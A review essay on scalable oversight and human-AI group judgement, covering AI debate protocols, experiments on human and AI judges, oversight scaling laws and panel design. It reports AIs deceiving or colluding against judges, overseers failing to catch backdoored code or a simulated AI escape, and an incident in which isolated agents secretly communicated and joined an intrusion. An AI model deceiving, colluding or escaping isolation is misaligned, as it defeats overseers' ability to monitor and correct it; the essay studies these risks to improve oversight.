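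In one simulation by Nettasinghe and Zhao, a stricter gate appears to prevent collapse. But they also reduced the weight on the AI's contributions from ten times the weight on people's to 1.2 times, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the gate alone.

They also fitted the part of the model that governs the archive's size to monthly counts of new Wikipedia pages for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The estimated coefficient for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96, and the one for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22. However, the researchers didn't count AI-written pages. They used Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for questions to an AI, so anything that made new pages follow page views more closely would look like AI writing.

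### What data would tell the models apart?

| Work | Theorems | Simulations | Experiments and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Threshold for updating speed; a global AI does worse than local ones on at least one topic | None | None |
| Collins and colleagues | None about the AI strategies they compare | The paradox persists with an AI; relearning breaks it | None |
| Le | The share of people who must keep finding out; when checking is stable | Populations of people who find out, ask or check | Small language models lose rare knowledge and give outdated answers |
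| Qiu and colleagues | Threshold for lock-in | Groups of AI agents move to extremes | Mixed changes in the variety of users' messages |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | None about the growth regimes | Growth, oscillation and collapse | Wikipedia's page counts, with AI writing inferred |

The theorems are guaranteed to hold only for populations that meet their assumptions, and none of the real-world data measure the whole loop from AI to people and back. A supplier could start measuring it by giving similar groups of hospitals AIs that it retrains at different intervals. If the models are right, less frequent retraining should help most on questions with stable answers and balanced training data, and do harm on questions whose answers change.

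Rogers' paradox predicts that decisions will become more accurate at first, but that this gain will fade as fewer people investigate for themselves. Testing this would take years of records on how accurate decisions were and how many people still investigated. If accuracy stayed high while investigation declined, the AI would probably be learning from the world directly, or people would be checking its answers with little effort.

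If lock-in is occurring, people should become more confident without new evidence and less willing to change their minds when contrary evidence arrives. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, which would separate the AI's influence from other changes over time. To test the web model, researchers would need to sample new pages and establish directly who or what wrote them.

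The drug-safety panel could begin by looking for the causes of the AI's known mistakes. If the AI omits a rare reaction that doctors once reported, the reaction was probably lost in copying. If a wrong answer was correct two years ago, the AI is out of date. If every document supporting a wrong answer traces back to one of the AI's earlier rulings, as the heart-rhythm guidelines do, the panel has found the feedback loop.

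## Can people tell when a more capable AI is wrong?

The drug-safety panel can trace a mistake to its cause only after someone recognises that the answer is wrong. If the AI were no better than the members, one of them could work out the answer herself and compare. When the AI is far more capable, they need a way to judge answers they couldn't have produced. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people or less capable AIs supervise systems more capable than themselves.

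### Why checking can be easier than solving

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who is told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly NP. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks that they can't do but can judge once they see the result.

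The panel can easily check the answers to some of its questions this way. If the AI says that a drug caused liver failure in at least one trial patient, it can name the patient, and the members can read her record even if they couldn't have found her among thousands of others.

The opposite answer is much harder to check. If the AI says that no patient had liver failure, one record could refute it, but to confirm it the members would have to read every record or rely on someone with a reason to look for the exception. Most claims that a drug is safe are hard to check for the same reason.

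Checking can also fail because a flaw is too subtle for a person to see, even when she looks directly at it. And if the harm takes years to appear, there may be no evidence of it yet when she checks.

### How a debate works

Irving and his co-authors proposed giving a second AI the job of looking for the exception. They call the method debate, and its simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
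2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most true and useful things.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a false statement pass.

Suppose 1,024 patients took a new drug in a trial. AI *X* says that 12 of them developed liver damage, no more than usual, and AI *Y* says the true number is higher. The judge has no time to read 1,024 records, so *X* has to say how many of the 12 were among the first 512 patients and how many were among the rest. *X* answers 5 and 7, and the judge checks that these add up to 12. If the total is too low, at least one of the two smaller counts must be too low, and *Y* says which. *X* then divides that half the same way. After ten rounds, only one patient is left. *X* says that patient 731 had no liver damage, *Y* says she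 did, and the judge reads her test results.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. If the first count is right, *Y* cannot win, because *X* can give the true number for any half *Y* picks. *X* therefore does best by telling the truth from the start. The judge only has to do ten additions and read one record.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. *Y* picks the objection it thinks *X* can't answer, and an AI that switches to another argument loses. The judge shouldn't stop as soon as one side seems right. In an example about choosing a holiday, Bali looks better than Alaska until one AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bali looks better again when the other AI mentions the express passport service.

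In theory, a weak judge who only checks single answers can handle problems in NP, and each extra turn of debate lets the judge handle harder ones. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

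The proof assumes that both AIs argue perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the final claim. The researchers call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and base the method on the claim that, in practice, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They designed debate mainly for training. An AI trained through many debates should learn to give answers that would hold up in one, and it can then answer ordinary questions without an opponent. In their first experiment, two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image-recognition program. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The AIs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. Likewise, the panel can't rely on its debate if someone has falsified patient 731's record.

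### When nobody can find the false step

In the liver example, *Y* could tell which half of the count was wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain what happens when it can't. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose *X* says that such a number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. *Y* knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because no known method can find the factors of a large enough number in a reasonable time. It has to pick a range to challenge and will probably pick one that contains no factor, so *X* wins the debate with a false answer.

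Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It appeared in experiments before anyone had a theory of it. On the panel, for example, *X* might defend a false conclusion with a long computer simulation of how the liver breaks down a drug. *Y* could know from patients' results that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step of the simulation fails.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposed an earlier remedy that lets the honest side win with limited computing. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, which loses much of the efficiency that debate was meant to provide.

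Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two AIs different jobs. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses points.

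Suppose the prover's answer depends on ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can identify which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% probability of being true and labels the answer as a whole false. The prover then picks a claim and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

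The researchers prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always limit a dishonest prover to roughly this result. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

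Their example is about drug research. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of the 40 would remove the majority. If those ten are equally likely to be any of the 40, each study has a one in four chance of being overturned, yet the conclusion is certain to fall, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

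This protocol therefore rejects some true answers because the only arguments for them are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that cost, since the judge can't tell a delicate true argument from a delicate false one. Another cost is that the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only

1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the number of levels of smaller claims. With *ρ* at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1. Training would have to pick out a very small advantage from a lot of noise.

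The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### What happened when people judged debates

None of these proofs can establish how well people judge arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten scientific developments that most people know little about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Each copy defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The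 participant then chose again.

Other participants questioned a single adviser, also Opus 4.5, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Two more groups read a debate, answered again and then discussed it, either with other people or with two AIs. The researchers also formed 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted.

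| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
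| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong, corrected for the number of tests.

In the first group, 19 people changed from the false statement to the true one and 4 changed the other way. With a single adviser, 16 changed to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so people followed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Average confidence in the single-adviser group still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than after a debate. As in the persuasion experiments, people had trouble telling a good case from a bad one when they heard only one side.

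The gain of 16 points in the first group probably overstates how much debate helps. These people started at 41%, worse than guessing, which left more room to improve. Three of the groups had followed the same procedure up to their second answer, and together their 324 members went from 48.5% right to 58.6%. Of these, 58 people changed to the true statement and 25 to the false one. So the benefit looks more like ten points, but the combined result is much less likely to be luck than the first group's alone.

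Another reason the comparison with a single adviser overstates debate's advantage is that the adviser often had to defend a false statement. People would do much better listening to an adviser as accurate as the panel's AI than they did with this one.

The data from Carro and colleagues don't establish their suggestion that the benefit carried over to related questions. People got 58.4% of those questions right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing.

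Voting gave the highest scores. Weighting votes by confidence did better than a simple majority by only two groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 63% of the time, so the gain from voting is about what one would expect. Discussing the debate with one another did not measurably help, as people were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward.

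People's confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy. Those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis.

These questions were about simple facts that anyone could look up, and no outside experts verified the statements the researchers wrote. The debaters may also have been poor liars. Developers train models such as Opus 4.5 to be truthful, and an earlier study by Carro and others found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. A system better at deception might have done more damage.

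Even so, judges would need to be far more accurate than this for the panel to overrule its AI. If a judge who is right 59% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI's answer is still 93% likely to be right. As with dissenting votes, the panel could still use such verdicts to choose which answers to investigate.

### Can weaker AIs do the judging?

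Training an AI through debate takes far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers would like weaker AIs to give most of them. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. When the researchers instructed judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic, two of the five commercial models clearly improved.

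The researchers also gave some judges on each AI panel a true belief and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. When every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than judges in a wrong minority did, even though those in correct minorities had been slightly more confident. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personalities, though the difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear only with seven judges.

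Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In several, the judge answered questions about a story without reading it, and the debaters could quote the relevant passage. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the judge could see everything.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate helps anyway. They used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can verify. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it, a second copy of that model critiqued the answer and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Neither copy had to defend something it thought was false. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that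 approves everything scores badly.

Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, including one in which Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. These differences may explain why the critic helped only some pairs, but Elasky and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis because they tested only five.

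Most of the benefit came from approving fewer wrong answers. That would matter in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches an AI that flawed reasoning is acceptable. However, the researchers didn't train any AI with these verdicts, and debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique worked about as well as a full debate, and it takes less computing. The experiment therefore supports having a critic, but provides little evidence about the step-by-step narrowing on which the theory depends. Carro and colleagues didn't require their debaters to narrow the dispute to one claim either.

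### Should the AIs argue or cooperate?

If a judge can't follow an argument between two experts, it may be better for the experts to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling 620 difficult questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and one was right. In one version, each adviser had to defend its answer for up to five turns. In the other, the advisers could change their minds and looked for the exact point on which they disagreed. A much weaker AI then chose the final answer.

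The judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate, on average across twelve combinations of judges, advisers and question sets. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading arguments that the two advisers wrote without seeing each other's work, and 19.6% of the time without advice.

However, the better of the two advisers alone was right 64.6% of the time. In each pair, the same adviser was better on all three question sets, so a judge who knew the advisers' track records could have done better, on average, by always following the better one.

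After the advisers cooperated, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, no objection remained to alert the judge to the error. On the hardest questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, judges were right 38% of the time after cooperation and 57% of the time after reading separate arguments. The advisers' reported confidence would not have exposed these traps, because advisers that ended up wrong had usually reported high confidence.

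Cooperation also depends on advisers trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues say. They add that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest systems. That may be true of the simple debates they tested, but the proof for the prover-estimator method covers dishonest provers.

Some theoretical work supports cooperation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that don't know which arguments the judge will accept and have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper describes problems on which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts they will learn the most from. This result, too, assumes that both debaters are trying to get the answer right.

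### What happens as the gap widens?

In most of these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens with larger gaps. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist another system. They then rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. An overseer whose score in a game is lower than its opponent's by *D* points should win with probability

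1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, that is 9.1%. But a model's general ability may not carry over fully to a particular game, so the researchers measured how skill in each role rose with general ability. They measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
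|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These are calculated rates for nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if three steps each worked 90% of the time, the chain would work 73% of the time. The rates fall further when the supervised systems are more capable.

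Debate did best because more capable judges chose the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three sets of questions, but on a fourth the judges hardly improved. The 51.7% is also less impressive than it looks beside the other figures, since a judge guessing at random would choose the right side in half of all single debates. Engels and colleagues point out that their debates assume the two debaters are really opposed, whereas advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

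A single Elo score may not measure the gap between judge and debaters that matters. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close, and the small open models too weak. People don't fit neatly on this scale, because they probably knew the least about the topics and still benefited from debate.

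Lechner and colleagues have a more basic objection to how researchers describe the gap. Most theorists treat the AI as an enormously powerful computer and study the hardest problems whose answers it can prove to a weak judge in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned. AlphaFold, for example, does well on a problem that looks intractable in general, presumably because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. Similarly, the panel's AI might have learned from millions of records that a certain pattern of test results comes before liver damage, without having a step-by-step argument that an opponent could attack.

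On this view, the main question is whether an AI can learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. The theorem about PSPACE doesn't answer this, because it shows only that a winning argument for the right answer exists. An AI in training still has to find that argument, and its only feedback is who won each debate, not which answer was correct.

That makes learning from debate very sensitive to bad verdicts. When an AI is instead given the answer to each question and *k* of those answers are wrong, good methods make only a little more than *k* extra mistakes in the long run. For debate, Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems, an AI that would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge will make at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. If *d* is 20 and the judge errs in 100 debates out of 10,000, the AI could make thousands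 of mistakes.

This is a worst-case result too, since the proof assumes the most damaging questions, and real ones may do less damage. But it also assumes a far more accurate judge than the people in Carro's experiment, who were wrong about 41% of the time after reading a debate.

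## How should a mixed group be organised to keep its judgements independent?

Judges who are each wrong about 41% of the time can still help a group if their errors are independent, so a mixed group needs rules for who sees what and when. The simplest rule for the drug-safety panel is that each member writes down an answer before seeing the AI's. Other rules cover which AIs review the answer, how much the members talk beforehand, and what records they keep.

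### Answering before the AI does

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes such features, which might require people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, slow the process down, or let people choose whether and when to see the recommendation.

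The forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so panel members would probably skip the procedure if it were optional. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

The experiment measured individuals' final decisions, but a group can also use their first answers. If a member records her answer before seeing the AI's, the panel can count it even if she later changes her mind. By the earlier calculation for the panel, five votes taken before a conversation with the AI correct 84 of its 500 errors, while votes taken afterwards correct about 3.

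The main drawback is that five people must study every question, including the 95% that the AI gets right. The panel could instead ask for blind answers on a random tenth of its questions. It would then correct only about 8 of the 500 errors, but it would still learn how accurate its members are without help. Members shouldn't choose the tenth themselves, because they would probably skip questions where the AI's answer seems obvious, and the AI will have got some of those wrong.

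### Choosing AI reviewers

The panel could also ask other AIs to review the answer. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators (the people or organisations that run them) and, where possible, from different model families. Each reviewer would record its assessment before seeing the others'. Using different operators also gives some protection against reviewers that favour their own operator's work.

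Models from different companies often share errors, so the panel would have to compare the reviewers' mistakes on old cases. It might then face a choice like the following, which uses invented figures for 10,000 questions.

| | Reviewer similar to the panel's AI | Less accurate but more different reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Share of the AI's errors that it repeats | 80% | 30% |
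| Disagreements with the AI | 200 | 1,700 |
| AI errors among those disagreements | 100 | 350 |

The different reviewer exposes more than three times as many errors as the similar one, but the panel has to investigate 1,700 disagreements to find them. If the panel had time for only 200 investigations, it would find 100 errors with the similar reviewer and about 41 with the different one. The different reviewer becomes the better choice once the panel can investigate about 490 of the 1,700 disagreements, or 29%.

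### Does it help to talk less?

Even people who form their own judgements can mislead one another by sharing results too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman showed how this could happen among scientists.

In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one that they already understand well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

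If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one gives the new treatment only a 46% chance of being better. They all go back to the old treatment and collect no more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. This happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at about 56% and run another test.

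Zollman then simulated small groups with three patterns of communication. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one researcher who exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle found the better treatment most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Among all networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be slower and more reliable. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect.

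The effect occurs only when a wrong belief cuts off the evidence that would correct it. This could happen if the panel wrongly rejects a drug, because hospitals stop using it and no new patients take it. If the panel wrongly approves a drug, patients keep taking it, and evidence of harm keeps arriving as long as someone follows them up. Zollman's simulated groups likewise always reached the truth when the old treatment was the better one.

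An AI could connect a whole profession without anyone planning it. If every hospital asks the same AI, and the AI summarises all the results so far, each hospital in effect sees every other hospital's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the Zollman effect occurs under fewer conditions than it first seemed. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

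Larger groups also gained little from having fewer links. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time and the treatments are almost equally good. The panel may sometimes be in this position, since a rare side effect can be hard to tell from chance.

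Another way to keep evidence coming in is for researchers to sometimes try the treatment they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues point to a related model in which well-connected groups do better when researchers do this. Instead of keeping doctors apart, the panel could ask a few hospitals to continue a careful trial of a drug it was about to reject, if the risk to patients was acceptable.

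People in these models share evidence. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) suggests that sharing opinions may be more harmful, using a model of people who are inclined to conform to their neighbours. In a cycle, they are more likely to say what they think. In a star, where everyone is connected only to one central person, what they say is particularly uninformative. If the panel's members all talk to the AI but not to one another, the panel is a star with the AI at the centre.

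*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of published claims about how drugs interact with genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers supporting a claim, they tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature, and later experiments were much less likely to confirm the claim. Close-knit groups may also differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't prove that collaboration caused the failures. Still, it suggests that the panel should care more about whether its studies use separate data and methods than about how often their authors talk.

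It may also be hard to stop AIs from communicating. Törnberg recounts an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone running a panel with several AI reviewers would need to check that the reviewers are not communicating with one another.

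### Assigning someone to disagree

Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI could act as devil's advocate when a team falls into groupthink, by presenting alternatives backed by data or drawing attention to views that only a few members hold. They report no trial of this idea.

Unlike an ordinary dissenter, a devil's advocate objects whether or not the answer is right, so the panel can learn only from its arguments and not from the fact that it objected. Since the panel's AI is right 95% of the time, a devil's advocate that always argues against it will argue for the wrong side 95% of the time. If the panel reverses its ruling whenever the advocate convinces it, the advocate has to be more than 19 times as likely to succeed against a wrong answer as against a right one to do more good than harm. The people who judged debates fell far short of that ratio. An assigned dissenter is safer if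 it can only ask for a check, such as another look at certain patients' records, and can't overturn the ruling by argument alone.

### Claims that people can test and trace

Marchal and colleagues also want AIs to state their claims in a form that others can prove wrong. When asked, an AI would list the evidence it used, explain how it chose that evidence and weighed conflicting findings, and say what conditions would make its conclusion no longer hold.

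Suppose the panel's AI predicts that no more than one in 10,000 patients who take a tablet will develop liver damage. If that is true, the chance of seeing twelve or more cases among the first 50,000 patients is less than 1%. The members can count cases without understanding how the AI reached its prediction. Marchal and colleagues warn that a detailed explanation can make people trust an answer they haven't checked. Counting cases is a fair test of the prediction even if the AI's explanation is wrong, but someone has to follow up 50,000 patients.

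The same paper proposes keeping detailed records of where information comes from. Each AI would carry a credential that identifies its owner, its version and the main data it learned from. When one AI asked another for information, both would log the exchange, including the sources behind the answer. Cryptographic signatures would make the records hard to forge.

Such records could help the panel count independent sources correctly, for example by showing that two reviewers run on the same model or that five reports all rely on one trial. But as the researchers point out, the records don't show whether a claim is true. They could also expose people to surveillance. Unless most AI companies adopted them, much material would have no record, and people might distrust accurate material for that reason alone.

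Marchal and colleagues use the name "knowledge sanctuaries" for protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them as a reference for both people and AIs. For the panel, a sanctuary might hold original trial records and doctors' own case reports. A sanctuary wouldn't maintain people's skills, since a doctor who has a correct textbook can still get out of practice at reading liver tests. To support those skills, the paper recommends teaching critical inquiry and investing in academics, librarians, journalists and others who produce and check knowledge. Such people would also need to keep adding to the sanctuary to stop it going out of date.

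### Rules for AI researchers

Törnberg's proposal applies to groups of AI agents that do research largely by themselves. Such agents can produce papers much faster than people can review them, so he suggests that operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other work. Reviewers would judge separately whether the evidence supports a claim and how important the claim is, so that unexciting results and failed replications could still be published. Authors could appeal editorial decisions, and every published claim would stay open to challenge. People would set the research goals and decide which risks are acceptable, while the agents chose their own methods.

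Each rule could go wrong. Agents might write superficial reviews to earn credits, or their operators might agree to approve one another's work. Törnberg therefore proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents do the same tasks under different rules. For example, some groups could assess papers independently and others after discussion, and researchers could plant errors in the papers to see which groups found more. Such comparisons are much easier to run with copies of an AI than with human institutions, whose members and histories always differ.

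Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, to illustrate his principles, but he reports no results from it. Nobody has yet tested either his design or the framework from Marchal and colleagues as a whole.

### AI as a mediator

Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested AI in the narrower role of helping a group state what it agrees on. In their system, the "Habermas Machine", participants gave their opinions, one language model drafted statements for the group, and a second predicted how strongly the participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticised the result and the system revised it.

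The trial ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements higher than human mediators' for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, and that the system took account of dissenting views instead of just following the majority.

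This procedure helps keep judgements independent because people can state their own opinions before they see a group statement. But the trial measured which statements people liked, and a group can like a statement that is false. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On the drug-safety panel, a mediator that played down one member's doubt about kidney patients to reach consensus could remove the only sign of an error.

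*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says that a mediator could write a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" instead of producing full agreement. This would suit the panel better. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an existing tool, Pol.is, that makes disagreements visible by grouping people according to how they vote on one another's statements.

Later trials provide less evidence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a second study of how information about AI-supported deliberation affects people's willingness to take part, but that study didn't test what an AI produced. *Habermolt* notes that any such system is still limited by the need for people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

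### AI-written fact-checks

AI already does much of the writing in Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AIs write notes too, while people would still decide which notes to show.

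The scoring method treats user *u*'s rating of note *n* as approximately

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous this user is, and *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ is how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. If only people on one side like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of their ratings and the score stays low. Agreement among people who tend to think alike therefore counts for less. The drug-safety panel would like to do the same, but it couldn't estimate these numbers reliably from five people.

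X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, and it shrank faster on the right.

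Even so, X showed the public only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

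*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. It used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

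Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that operates the system, describe the AI notes as an addition to human ones, but by their figures people may be publishing fewer notes than before. For every 100 notes published per day in September 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived, there were 186 in September 2026. If the team's AI still wrote 52% of them, as it did in June, it wrote about 97, which leaves 89 from everyone else, including other AIs. This is only a rough estimate, because the share and the total come from different months, and volunteers may have left for reasons other than the AI notes.

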